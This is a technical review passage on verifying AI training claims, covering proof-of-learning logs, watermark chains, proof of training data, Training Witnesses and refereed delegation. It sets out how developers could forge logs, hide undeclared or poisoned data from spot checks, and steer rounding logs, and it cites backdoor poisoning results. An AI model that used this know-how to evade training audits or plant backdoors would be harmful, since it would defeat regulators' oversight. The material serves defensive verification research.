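They also derived limits on what a cheap method could look like. Let M be the average cost of honest training and σ² its variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an honest run costs at most a fraction c of the average is limited by

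P(cost ≤ cM) ≤ σ² / ((1 − c)² M²)

If the standard deviation of the computation used by honest runs is 10% of the average, at most 4% of those runs use half the average or less. A thief therefore can't rely on a lucky run. But this bound doesn't cover methods that make cleverer use of the final weights.

Learning theorists don't yet know whether such a method exists. Fang and colleagues believe nobody now has one for deep networks, but they acknowledge that experiments can't rule out untried methods. They conclude that a formal proof of the scheme's robustness isn't currently possible.

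### Repairing the replay check

#### Scaled tolerances

A fixed tolerance makes no distinction between an error of 0.005 in an update of length 1 and the same error in an update of length 0.006. In the first case, the replay nearly matches the log. In the second, the error is almost as large as the update itself. Fang and colleagues therefore propose a tolerance that depends on the recorded update g and the verifier's update g′:

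δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

This also limits the difference in direction. With α = 1, the two updates can pass only if the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. The verifier can therefore reject a replay that moves the model in a very different direction, even if both updates are short.

With α = 1, this tolerance rejected Fang and colleagues' forgeries and those from earlier work. It also accepted honest logs in all five runs with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, which produces very small updates. These results are encouraging, but they come from small image classifiers. In low-precision training, honest updates may sometimes be no larger than the rounding noise, and a scaled tolerance would then reject them. Fang and colleagues don't claim that their rule is optimal or that it will stop all future forgeries. Exact arithmetic could remove the need for a tolerance if both parties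 can produce identical bits.

#### Shorter intervals

Errors have less time to build up over a shorter interval, so the verifier can use a smaller δ. The verifier should set the interval, because a prover who can choose it can obtain a more generous tolerance. Zhang and colleagues published the first counterexample in 2021, getting forged logs accepted for CIFAR-100 with intervals of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1. According to Fang and colleagues, this attack failed when both were ten times smaller. Fang and colleagues' own forgeries work with short intervals too, so shortening the interval can't replace a better tolerance.

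The drawback is storage, as the table above shows. *OVIG* (2026) faces the same trade-off. It divides a run of N steps into intervals of s steps and stores the weights and optimizer state at each boundary. The prover commits to these states, and a committee replays an interval from its committed starting state with the same batches, seeds and settings. *OVIG* still has to allow for differences between honest machines.

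#### Commitment to the data

Jia and colleagues' log already includes hashes of the training data. Fang and colleagues consider these hashes essential because they force a forger to prepare data for the entire run in advance. Committing to the random seed would also restrict the choice of batches.

Jia and colleagues assumed that the developer would normally release the dataset. Fang and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary, since the developer can publish the hashes and send the relevant batches to the verifier through a secure channel. This keeps the data from the public but not from the verifier. It also doesn't prevent the forgeries that exploited the loose, fixed tolerance δ, since they didn't require the original data.

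### Chained watermarks

Some developers may be unwilling to show their data even to a verifier. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the replay with a series of watermarks. Each watermark is a pattern of bits hidden in the weights, and anyone with the right key can read it.

PoLO divides training into stretches called shards, each of which ends once the model carries a new watermark. The process begins with a nonce, a random number from the verifier. For shard x, the developer calculates

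h = H(W(x−1), x, nonce, identity)

where H is a cryptographic hash function, W(x−1) is the checkpoint at the end of the previous shard, and the identity is the developer's own. Fixed rules turn h into the watermark, the key for reading it and the positions of the weights that will carry it. The developer then trains the model on its usual task while also pushing those weights towards the required pattern. It finishes the shard with a small direct adjustment to them and adds some random noise to other weights to protect the training data.

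The verification works as follows:

1. The verifier chooses a shard, and the developer sends the checkpoints from its beginning and end.
2. The verifier tests the later checkpoint on a public test set and rejects it if the accuracy is too low.
3. It calculates h from the earlier checkpoint and derives the expected watermark.
4. It reads the actual watermark from the later checkpoint and calculates the share of matching bits.
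5. If enough bits match, it accepts the shard and can continue backwards to earlier ones.

Unrelated weights would match about half the bits by chance. For a 100-bit watermark, the probability that they match at least 90 bits is about 10^-17. Changing a checkpoint also changes the hash that determines the next watermark, so a forger who alters one part of the chain must rebuild everything after it.

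Deng and colleagues tested PoLO on two types of image classifier and on BERT, an older language model. Verification took 1.5% to 10% of the computation of traditional replay methods, and the verifier detected watermarks with 99% accuracy. The forgeries they tried took 1.1 to 4 times the resources needed to produce the evidence honestly. At the low end of that range, a slightly more efficient attack would take fewer resources than honest work.

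Deng and colleagues also assume a marketplace that refuses to sell models without a valid watermark. Their analysis doesn't cover a thief who removes the watermark and uses the model privately, or an attacker willing to spend more than honest training would cost.

PoLO is more efficient because its verifier checks a chain for evidence of effort and ownership, without repeating any training or seeing the data. The verifier therefore can't tell whether the claimed data and settings produced the weights, so a valid chain doesn't establish the procedure claim. PoLO also alters the weights and needs the verifier's nonce before training begins, whereas Jia and colleagues' method leaves training unchanged and lets a developer prepare the log without the verifier's help.

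### Making cheating unprofitable

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme for a market in which people earn rewards for training models. They aim only to make cheating unprofitable, rather than to catch every false log. The prover trains with random seeds that the system assigns, and the verifier replays a random selection of stages. A prover who skips more of the work is more likely to be caught and lose the reward.

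A few checks can be enough to deter cheating. As a simplified example, suppose a worker receives $100 for training that costs $80, and the verifier checks one stage at random. An honest worker makes $20. A worker who skips 10% of the stages spends only $72 but has a 10% chance of losing the payment, so the expected profit is 0.9 × $100 − $72 = $18. Skipping half the stages reduces it to $10. In this example, honest training earns the most whenever the payment is greater than the cost of training, even though a single check would usually miss a small amount of cheating.

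Zhao and colleagues study the ratio of verification computation to training computation. In the original scheme, this ratio stays constant as the number of epochs E grows. In theirs, it falls in proportion to (log E)/E, or to 1/E if provers also put down a deposit comparable to the reward. Ignoring a constant factor, the (log E)/E ratio is about 4.6% for 100 epochs and 0.7% for 1,000. Developers of large language models often train on most of their data only once, so they would have to divide the run into many stages to get a similar benefit.

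Jia and colleagues' prover sends full weights throughout the run, so the amount of data sent is proportional to E · |W|. Zhao and colleagues also reduce this amount, to the order of E + |W| · log E, or E + |W| with a deposit.

Assigned seeds only partly replace the tolerance that earlier forgeries exploited, because they fix the random choices in training but not the rounding. Zhao and colleagues say that the seeds replace the tolerance, but they acknowledge the rounding problem in a footnote, where they suggest high-precision arithmetic with a tolerance too small for any meaningful attack. The scheme therefore still needs a usable bound on the noise in honest training. Building the prover's identity into the seeds also makes it harder for someone else to present the same run as their own.

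Verifiers need incentives too, since one who approves every log without replaying anything will rarely be wrong if almost all provers are honest. Zhao and colleagues use a "capture-the-flag" protocol to prevent this, and *SEDULity* (2025) adapts it for a blockchain, where a random flag helps generate the seed for each training stage. A verifier can work out the flag and report it after replaying the stage, but otherwise has to guess.

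Incentives work only if the verifier knows what a cheater could gain. In the example above, suppose somebody pays the worker $5 to plant a backdoor by altering one stage out of 100. One random check would catch this 1% of the time, so the worker would lose $1 on average and still profit from the bribe. A larger deposit would deter this worker, but it may not deter an attacker who values the backdoor more highly or a developer who wants to hide illegal training from a regulator.

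## Proving which data went into a training run

A proof-of-learning log is meant to show who trained a model, but regulators and copyright holders usually care more about which data it was trained on. Choi and colleagues introduced the term "proof of training data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights.

The opponent is also more determined. Unlike a thief, a developer who trained on forbidden data may be willing to spend more computation on a forgery than the training itself took. Choi and colleagues therefore want a protocol to resist every attack that is computationally feasible. It has to satisfy two conditions:

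- Uniqueness: the developer can't find a different dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights through a valid series of checkpoints.
- Faithfulness: if the checkpoints didn't come from training on the declared data, the verifier can detect it.

An ordinary log doesn't satisfy the uniqueness condition because a developer can replace batches after training and still show nearly the same model, as Suliman and colleagues explain. The protocol therefore has to restrict the developer's choices before training begins.

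### Evidence from the finished model alone

A data owner who can only query the finished model can sometimes prove that it was trained on their data. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a public trust that would license internet data to AI companies in return for a share of their revenue. The trust would hide secret signatures in its data. Each signature pairs an input with an answer that a model is unlikely to give unless it was trained on that pair. Chan and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can build signatures that are reliable, hard to find and harmless to the model.

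Ordinary membership inference tests are weaker evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) points out that nobody knows how often such a test would lead to a false accusation, since that depends on how the model would have behaved without the disputed record. Choosing the record at random makes that rate calculable. Suppose an author picks one string at random from 1,000 equally suitable ones and publishes only that one. If the developer never used it, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model gives it the lowest loss of the 1,000.

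A signature doesn't rule out other data, so Chan and colleagues would also require a proof-of-learning log.

A failed search for other data doesn't settle the matter either, because failing to detect a dataset is not evidence of its absence. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point and proposes a test, PRISM, that looks for evidence of absence directly. The test needs a reference model that wasn't trained on the disputed documents, such as one that predates them. Two models that weren't trained on a set of documents tend to rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict, and training on the documents disturbs this ranking. In one experiment, a 410-million-parameter model's ranking of some Wikipedia articles had a correlation of 0.84 with a reference model's. The correlation fell to 0.25 after the 410-million-parameter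 model was trained further on data that included the articles.

To decide how much agreement is enough, PRISM trains a copy of the reference model on the documents while making it imitate the suspect model. If the suspect model's ranking is significantly closer to the original reference model's than to the copy's, PRISM counts this as evidence that the suspect model wasn't trained on the documents. It can work with as few as 100 documents. But it tests the collection as a whole, so it can't rule out that the developer used a few of the documents.

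### A seed that depends on the data

Choi and colleagues instead have the developer hand over a training log that contains the data, the settings and the checkpoints. What they add is a rule for the random seed. Before training, the developer hashes each of its examples d₁ to dₐ, joins the hashes to a number r of its own choice, and hashes the result:

s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r )

Public pseudorandom generators, which always produce the same random-looking numbers from the same seed, turn the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the examples. The developer sets aside the last examples in this order as a validation set. The verifier can repeat the calculation from the hashes alone.

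This blocks the forgeries that rely on invented or rearranged batches. To design a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, an attacker has to know the weights at that point in the run. But adding the batch to the dataset changes s, and with it the starting weights and the order of everything else. Deleting a book from the record after training also changes the order, so the shortened dataset no longer fits the saved checkpoints.

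The number r has 32 bits, so an honest developer can train on the same dataset with about 4.3 billion different seeds. A dishonest one could get more seeds by making trivial edits to the data. Choi and colleagues argue that trying many seeds wouldn't help anyone reach a particular set of final weights. A layer with 100 hidden units, for example, has about 10^158 orderings that leave what the model computes unchanged. Random starting weights are equally likely to lead to any of these orderings. If the weights for most orderings are far apart, a new run has almost no chance of ending near the ones the attacker wants.

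This argument is informal and doesn't establish when the arrangements really are far apart. It fails for linear models, where every starting point can lead to the same result. The method also needs the data before training starts. A developer who receives data in large batches can calculate a new seed for each batch, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour generates much of the data.

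### Signs of recent training

The seed establishes which order the developer should have used. To check whether the checkpoints came from training in that order, Choi and colleagues use an effect that they believe nobody had documented before. A language model does unusually well on the examples it has just seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measure it with a memorization score:

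M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on example d

The score is positive if the model predicts d better than it predicts unseen text. They then calculate how much the score rises over a segment of training, which runs from one checkpoint to the next:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the validation loss is 3.30 before the segment and 3.29 after it, while the loss on d falls from 3.32 to 3.19. The memorization score rises from −0.02 to 0.10, so Δ is 0.12. For validation examples, Δ averages zero by definition.

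To test the order, the verifier finds the median Δ for examples from the whole dataset. If a checkpoint is unrelated to the segment that supposedly produced it, each example from the segment has a 50% chance of being above the median. Chance could still put at least 60 out of 100 examples above it, with a probability of 2.8%, but the probability of at least 600 out of 1,000 is less than one in a billion.

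A related test estimates whether the developer skipped some of the declared data. It looks at the examples whose Δ falls within the lowest 10% of the values for the validation set, and calculates

λ = (share of such examples in the segment) / (share in the validation set)

Suppose only 1% of examples used in training have such a low Δ. If the developer trained on the whole segment, λ = 1% / 10% = 0.1. If the developer skipped half of it, the share with such a low Δ rises to half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%, and λ is 0.55. Apart from sampling error, λ is never lower than the fraction skipped, so a low value shows that the developer skipped little of the segment. A high value is a reason to look more closely.

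The full check combines these tests with replay:

1. The verifier recalculates the seed and compares the starting weights and data order with the log.
2. It runs the memorization tests on about 1% of the examples in every segment.
3. It looks for sudden changes in the validation loss, and for segments in which the weights moved much further than in neighbouring ones.
4. It retrains every suspicious segment and a few random ones, and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints.

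The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as training, because they run only forward passes on the equivalent of 4% of the data, which takes about a third of the computation of training on it. Retraining is extra. In the main experiment, retraining one of the 18 segments would add 5.6% of the computation used for training.

### What the tests catch and miss

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models (70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters), whose developers had released the exact data order. Memorization of data usually peaked at the checkpoint just after the model had trained on it. They then simulated four kinds of cheating on GPT-2.

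| Attack | What they simulated | Memorization tests | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | A switch to a different run after checkpoint 9 | Memory of earlier data stops abruptly | A jump in the weights |
| Invented checkpoints | Weighted averages of two real checkpoints | The usual peak is missing | None in the validation loss |
| Skipped data | 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment left out | λ exposes all three | Retraining can confirm it |
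| Added data | 5% or 50% extra in one segment | Nothing unusual | A jump in the weights, confirmed by retraining |

The last row matters most for showing that data was left out of training. The verifier can't test whether a model has memorized data the verifier doesn't know about, so it has to detect that data's effect on the weights.

Choi and colleagues didn't determine the smallest addition they could detect. The smallest they tried on GPT-2 was 5% of one segment, about 25 million tokens of computer code. On the smallest Pythia model, it was one thirty-second of a segment. Retraining exposed both, but a verifier first has to pick the right segment to retrain. In the Pythia test, the weights jumped suspiciously when data was added mid-training, but they don't claim that this happens in the first and last segments. They acknowledge that an attacker who adds a modest amount of data to a few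 segments would escape detection, and that the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

Some combinations of attacks remain untested. A developer could skip as much declared data as it secretly adds, so that the weights move a normal distance, but the test for skipped data may then reveal the omission. The developer could also hide a large change by training with a lower learning rate than it reports.

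The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging because those are the models regulators care about. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, almost disappearing in the 70-million-parameter model but remaining visible in the 1-billion-parameter model.

The verifier in this protocol sees the developer's data, weights and code, and needs hardware that can roughly reproduce a segment. Choi and colleagues suggest running the check on an isolated cluster that both parties trust. If the verifier lacks the compute to retrain a whole segment, it could ask the developer to repeat that segment with more frequent checkpoints, then run the protocol on the smaller pieces.

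### Training Witnesses

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma presented Training Witnesses, a system that records every step instead of one checkpoint per thousand steps. It also moves the replay to the trainer's side, where a prover program runs on the same machine as the training software and replays about 1% of the steps during training. The prover produces a certificate that a verifier can check on a single processor core.

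The certificate begins with hashes of the starting weights, the optimizer state and the code that performs an update. The system also measures the size of that code, since a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it. For each step, the prover program then does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights and optimizer state, along with hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
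3. It hashes these records together with the previous ones and a one-time random number. The result decides, with a probability of 1%, whether to replay the step.
4. For a replay, it repeats the update from the same starting point. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the record before it, and replaces the signing key.

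The trainer commits to the result of a step before the draw that selects which steps to check, as any spot check requires. Changing an old record would break the chain of hashes. The program signs each record with a different key, and earlier keys can't be calculated from later ones, so someone who stole the current key couldn't forge earlier signatures.

#### The fingerprint of the weights

Saving all the weights at every step would take too much storage, so Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns, then hash the product. Activation-DiFR compresses activations in a similar way to compare two runs of a model.

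If a row has two weights, (1, 2), and Q has a single column, (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 0.6·1 + 0.8·2 = 2.2. If a trainer changes only the first weight, to 1.1, the projection becomes 2.26. To keep it at 2.2, the trainer has to change both weights, for example to (1.8, 1.4). In general, if Q has l columns, a change to a row that leaves the projection intact must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row, which makes a small edit harder to hide.

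#### Searching for a passage

The program hashes each batch in two ways. A secure hash covers the batch as a whole. A rolling hash covers every run of L consecutive tokens, so that anyone can later search for a passage:

H(t₁, …, t_L) = t₁·a^(L−1) + t₂·a^(L−2) + … + t_L (mod p)

With L = 3, a = 10 and p = 97, the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 contain the runs 314, 141 and 415, whose remainders are 23, 44 and 27. To find out whether the run 1, 4, 1 was in the data, a verifier calculates its remainder, 44, and looks for it in the certificate. A real system uses a much larger p, so unrelated passages rarely share a hash.

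The verifier answers an inclusion query by looking for the passage's hash in at least one step, and an exclusion query by checking that the hash is missing from every step. If every record is true, a missing hash proves the passage wasn't used, because the same tokens always produce the same hash. A match is slightly weaker evidence because different text can produce the same hash. Rolling hashes aren't designed to resist deliberate collisions, so a trainer who wants credit for safety data it never used might be able to construct other text with matching hashes. A verifier could prevent this by asking to see the batch and checking it against the secure hash.

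In practice, exclusion is still the harder claim, since a single false record can hide the passage.

An exclusion query also finds only exact token matches. If L is 50, changing every 50th token of a novel removes every match. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership in a training set an "inherently fuzzy concept" and argues that definitions should also consider where the data came from and how the developer processed them.

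Some data owners can't reveal the records they want to search for. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a Delft master's thesis by a different Sharma, considers a bank that suspects a company of training on stolen customer records. The bank commits to the records it has authorized for use, the company commits to its training set, and an auditor uses cryptographic proofs to check every training example against the bank's list without seeing either. Each check takes 4.5 milliseconds and adds 20 kB of data, so checking a million examples adds 20 GB.

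The thesis combines this with a proof of the training itself, but only for linear and logistic regression with at most 23 features. The training proof and the list check use separate commitments, and nothing yet forces them to contain the same data, so a company could train on one dataset and have the auditor check another.

### How well the record works

Liu and Sharma tested Training Witnesses on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs split across two graphics processors. For the largest model, which had 2.02 billion parameters, it made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, while a full run for a model of that size would typically use tens of billions. In a test on a smaller model, most of the extra time went into copying the optimizer state and writing the certificate.

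When the program needs the earlier weights, it subtracts the latest update from the current ones, which avoids keeping an extra copy. Rounding can make the result inexact, so the software must ensure that this error never causes an honest trainer to be rejected.

In the data experiments, the trainer replaced, added or left out sequences without declaring it. The detection rates closely matched the theory. With a 1% replay rate, the system was almost certain to catch changes that Liu and Sharma considered large enough for effective poisoning. They also report that it caught added data far more reliably than Choi and colleagues' method. But the comparison seems to use only that method's memorization tests, whereas Choi and colleagues rely on retraining to find additions.

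#### When the false steps are concentrated

These experiments spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which produces many false steps. A trainer who wants to avoid detection would concentrate it in as few steps as possible. The table applies the spot-check formula from the first section, again assuming that a replay always exposes a false step.

| False steps | Chance of detection at 1% replay | Replay rate needed for 95% detection |
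|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 45% |
| 25 | 22% | 11% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

A trainer who fits the undeclared data into five steps thus has a 95% chance of receiving a valid certificate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Attacks that put more poisoned documents in each batch needed more of them overall.

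A trainer who gets caught might start again. Liu and Sharma's rules count an abandoned run as a failure, and they estimate that a cheater would need about 100 full training runs to get one that escapes detection. That estimate seems wrong. With k false steps, the expected number of attempts is 1/0.99^k, which is about 20 for 300 false steps, 2.7 for 100, and barely more than one for five. The rule against restarting therefore matters much more than the cost of another run.

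#### What the proof guarantees

Liu and Sharma also prove a limit on how often cheating can succeed, but the limit is weak in the worst case. If a model has 2 billion weights and Q has 40 columns, a trainer could alter 41 weights in one row without changing the fingerprint. If the optimizer state is also correct, a replay can expose the change only through one randomly chosen weight, and the chance that this weight was altered is about one in 50 million.

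It is less clear whether anyone could use such a change. Training on undeclared data normally alters the optimizer state too, which the replay checks in full. Liu and Sharma tried to make harmful changes to a 100-million-parameter model, adjusting its weights to alter its output on selected text while preserving its fingerprint and normal behaviour. The fingerprint still exposed every change that meaningfully affected the output. This is reassuring, but it covers only one small model and the attacks they tried.

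The guarantee does not cover the starting weights. Liu and Sharma allow any starting weights so that the system also works for fine-tuning, and they assume the verifier can inspect them for hidden training. For a run that starts from scratch, Choi and colleagues' seed rule would cover the starting weights too.

#### A trusted program on an untrusted machine

All these detection rates depend on the security of the prover program, which runs on a computer that the trainer controls. The program chooses which steps to replay, replays them and signs the results. If the trainer could extract the signing key or alter the program, the trainer could sign a false record for every step, and replaying a larger share of the steps would not improve detection.

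The practical version relies on white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that someone who can inspect it still can't find its keys or change how it works. Liu and Sharma describe this protection as an engineering assumption rather than a proven property. The prover program also shares a Python environment with the trainer's code, and they call their safeguards against tampering there "best-effort".

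They tested this by giving the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asking it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent worked for eight hours and failed. They acknowledge that this test does not replace a professional security audit, and a developer with something valuable to hide could spend months on the same task.

The formal proofs assume a stronger version, in which the prover program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. The virtual machine produces a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the trainer's computer. The overheads were measured on the faster, obfuscated version. That version could suit a research leaderboard, where few people would attack the software to gain a higher place. A regulator who suspects deliberate concealment would need the stronger version or some other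 protection for the program.

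## Bit-exact replay and the settlement of disputes

Most known forgeries exploit the verifier's tolerance for rounding differences. If every honest party gets identical bits, the verifier needs no tolerance and can repeat the run, hash the final weights and compare the hash with the developer's. One undeclared training example would almost certainly change the hash.

A mismatch shows only that at least one party is wrong. Refereed delegation is a way to find out which one without a third full run. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described this for ordinary computer programs in 2013, and Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues adapted it to machine learning in *Verde* (2025).

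### Finding the disputed step

The two trainers start from the same state, meaning the weights and the optimizer state, and each hashes its state after every step. Suppose they disagree about the result of a 16-step run. The referee asks both for the hash of the state halfway through, then keeps halving the range that contains the disagreement:

| Round | State compared | Hashes | Remaining range |
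|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | match | 8 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | differ | 8 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | match | 10 to 12 |
| 4 | 11 | differ | 10 to 11 |

The referee then obtains state 10, checks it against the hash that both trainers gave, and repeats the one step that leads to state 11. The trainer whose hash doesn't match the referee's result loses.

This search is called bisection. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a million-step run needs 20 rounds. With 32-byte hashes, the two trainers send 1,280 bytes in total before the referee repeats the disputed step.

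A dishonest trainer gains nothing by lying during the search. Whatever it reports, the search ends at a step where both trainers gave the same starting state but different results. If the other trainer is honest, that starting state is correct and so is the honest trainer's result.

Srivastava and colleagues use bisection to settle disputes between a trainer and an auditor. The client asks for an audit only if it suspects something, and the auditor then repeats the training. Both parties store hashes of their checkpoints in Merkle trees. If the roots differ, the parties follow the differing hashes down the tree until they find two neighbouring checkpoints where they agree on the earlier one but not the later one. A judge can then repeat the training between those two checkpoints. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. The auditor is also accountable, because it has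 to show where the trainer went wrong.

### Why one honest participant is enough

A client who takes a majority vote among three trainers gets the wrong model if two of them collude. With refereed delegation, the honest trainer wins its dispute against each of the others, so the client gets the right model even if only one of a hundred trainers is honest. Srivastava and colleagues likewise assume that at least one of the auditors the client consults is honest.

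The guarantee fails if every trainer is dishonest. If all the trainers return the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they return different false results, the referee rejects all but one and accepts the one that remains. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, which could happen if they all rented machines in the same data centre.

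This assumption is easier to defend when a client picks two competing cloud companies, because the client has some reason to think they won't collude, than when a regulator investigates a developer. The regulator has to find an auditor with enough hardware to repeat the run, and the developer has to trust that auditor with its weights and data. Liu and Sharma avoid the need for a second honest trainer by replaying sampled steps inside a protected program, but their guarantee depends on that program.

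Refereed delegation also takes at least twice the computation of the original job, even if no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues expect the total to stay below ten times the original, including the slowdown from reproducible arithmetic. They estimate that cryptographic proofs take 10,000 times the original or more.

### Recording the rounding decisions

All of this requires honest parties to get identical bits, which different chips normally don't produce. Srivastava and colleagues address this by calculating with more digits than the final model needs and rounding after each layer. The chips disagree mainly in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference.

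Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to one decimal place. The trainer's chip gives 2.4499, which rounds to 2.4, and the auditor's gives 2.4501, which rounds to 2.5. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor also rounds down and gets 2.4.

The auditor can't copy every rounding decision the trainer makes, though. If the trainer gets 2.4001 and the auditor gets 2.3999, both should round to 2.4. The trainer rounds down to get 2.4, but the auditor would get 2.3 if it also rounded down. To prevent this, the trainer records "ignore" whenever its result is within a set threshold of the rounded value. A threshold of 0.02 gives the right instruction in both examples.

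In the real system, the parties compute in 64-bit floating point and round to 32 bits, in both the forward and backward passes. Each log entry has three possible values (down, ignore or up), and five entries fit into one byte because they have 3^5 = 243 combinations and a byte can hold 256 values. Srivastava and colleagues set separate thresholds for different kinds of layer by comparing results from pairs of chips. Convolutions needed a lower threshold than normalization layers because convolution results differed more between chips.

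A shared random seed was also not enough. Srivastava and colleagues found that, with the same seed, PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, gave identical random numbers on all the chips they tried only for lists of up to 40,960 entries. As the lists got longer, more of the chips deviated. The researchers fixed this by generating long lists in shorter pieces.

In tests of the method on three types of NVIDIA graphics processor (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights.

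| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Full training on CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Trainer's time per step | 1.2 times the baseline | 1.4 times the baseline |
| Auditor's time per step | 1.3 times the baseline | 1.7 times the baseline |

The baseline is training without rounding or disk access. Srivastava and colleagues don't state the baseline's precision, and they list slow high-precision training as a separate limitation, so the full slowdown compared with ordinary 32-bit training may be larger.

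Storage is a greater obstacle. At 96 MB per step, a log of all 100 epochs of ResNet-50 training would take about 7.5 TB, while the model's weights take only 92 MB. The log also grows with the amount of data in each batch. The GPT-2 test used only 512 tokens per step. If the log grew in proportion, a batch of a million tokens would need about 39 GB per step, even for a model as small as the one tested.

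Nearly all of this storage holds rounding decisions that the auditor never needs. The auditor had to correct its own rounding only 20 to 25 times per step, while the trainer logged tens or hundreds of millions of decisions. With coarser rounding, the two chips agreed without corrections in these tests, and the models were no less accurate. Predicting which results will fall near a rounding boundary could make the log much smaller, but nobody has a reliable way to do this yet.

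#### Can a trainer abuse the log?

A trainer who knows the auditor's chip can find the results that fall near a rounding boundary and use the log to choose which way each one rounds. With n such results, the trainer can choose among 2^n models, all of which pass the audit.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that this power is limited, partly because there are so few corrections. But even 20 choices per step allow a vast number of possible models over thousands of steps. Their better argument is that these models are close together. The weights of models trained on different chips were about 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for models trained on the same data in a different order, so a client who would accept any order has little reason to worry about the smaller difference. The researchers haven't shown that a trainer couldn't steer the model towards some harmful property, and leave this for future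 work.

Their argument also assumes that the auditor follows the log only near a boundary. But under the published correction rule, the auditor follows a recorded "down" whenever its own result would round up, however far that result is from the boundary. An auditor should add a check on this distance, because without it the trainer could shift many more values by one rounding step each.

### Fixing the order of operations

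Arun and colleagues get identical results from different chips by fixing the order of the calculations, so the trainer doesn't need to keep a rounding log. Their library, RepOps (short for Reproducible Operators), replaces the standard versions of common operations such as matrix multiplication and exponentials.

Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum. RepOps adds the terms of each sum one after another in a fixed order, but a chip can still calculate many entries at the same time, and the order in which it finishes them doesn't affect the result. However, the chip can't split a long sum among its processing units, so some of them may be idle, especially when the matrices are small.

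The table shows how much longer each task took with RepOps than with PyTorch's usual routines, both in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Model | Graphics processor | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
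| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Training the 1-billion-parameter model thus took 1.7 times as long on an A100 and 4.7 times as long on a T4, which has less memory. For multiplication of large matrices alone, Arun and colleagues put the overhead below 30% in one place and at 30% to 60% in another, but their measurements level off at about 35% on a T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090.

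These figures probably understate the slowdown a developer would notice, since developers usually train large models in faster 16-bit formats. Arun and colleagues say their approach works at lower precision, but the version of RepOps they tested supported only 32-bit arithmetic, because that is the precision at which chips most widely follow a common standard. It also guaranteed identical results only for programs that ran on a single graphics processor. Training across several would also require combining their partial results in a fixed order.

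### From a step to a single operation

Repeating even one training step may be too much for a referee with an ordinary computer. A large model's state takes up many gigabytes, and running the step needs even more memory. Verde, a dispute protocol by Arun and colleagues, therefore continues the search inside the step.

It also changes the search for the disputed step, because hashing the state after every step is slow. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds on the test computer, so doing this for a million steps would take one such machine nearly six months.

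The trainers instead save N checkpoints during the run and send the referee all N hashes at once. They then rerun only the segment where the hashes first differ, saving N new checkpoints inside it, and repeat this until the segment is a single step. With N = 100, a dispute over a million steps takes three rounds instead of 20, and each trainer reruns about 1% of the steps. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the weights alone in 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes. With N = 20, they take up a few hundred gigabytes, but each trainer reruns about 5% of the steps.

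To search within the step, Verde represents its forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update as a computation graph. Each node is one operation, such as a matrix product, and its outgoing edges show which operations use its result. Both trainers hash every node's description, inputs and outputs, and send the hashes in a fixed order. The referee checks that each trainer's hashes match the Merkle root that trainer gave for the step, so neither can change its earlier account of the step. The referee then finds the first node whose hashes differ and asks both trainers to reveal its details.

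What the referee does next depends on what they disagree about:

- The operation or its connections: the referee compares both versions with the model the client specified.
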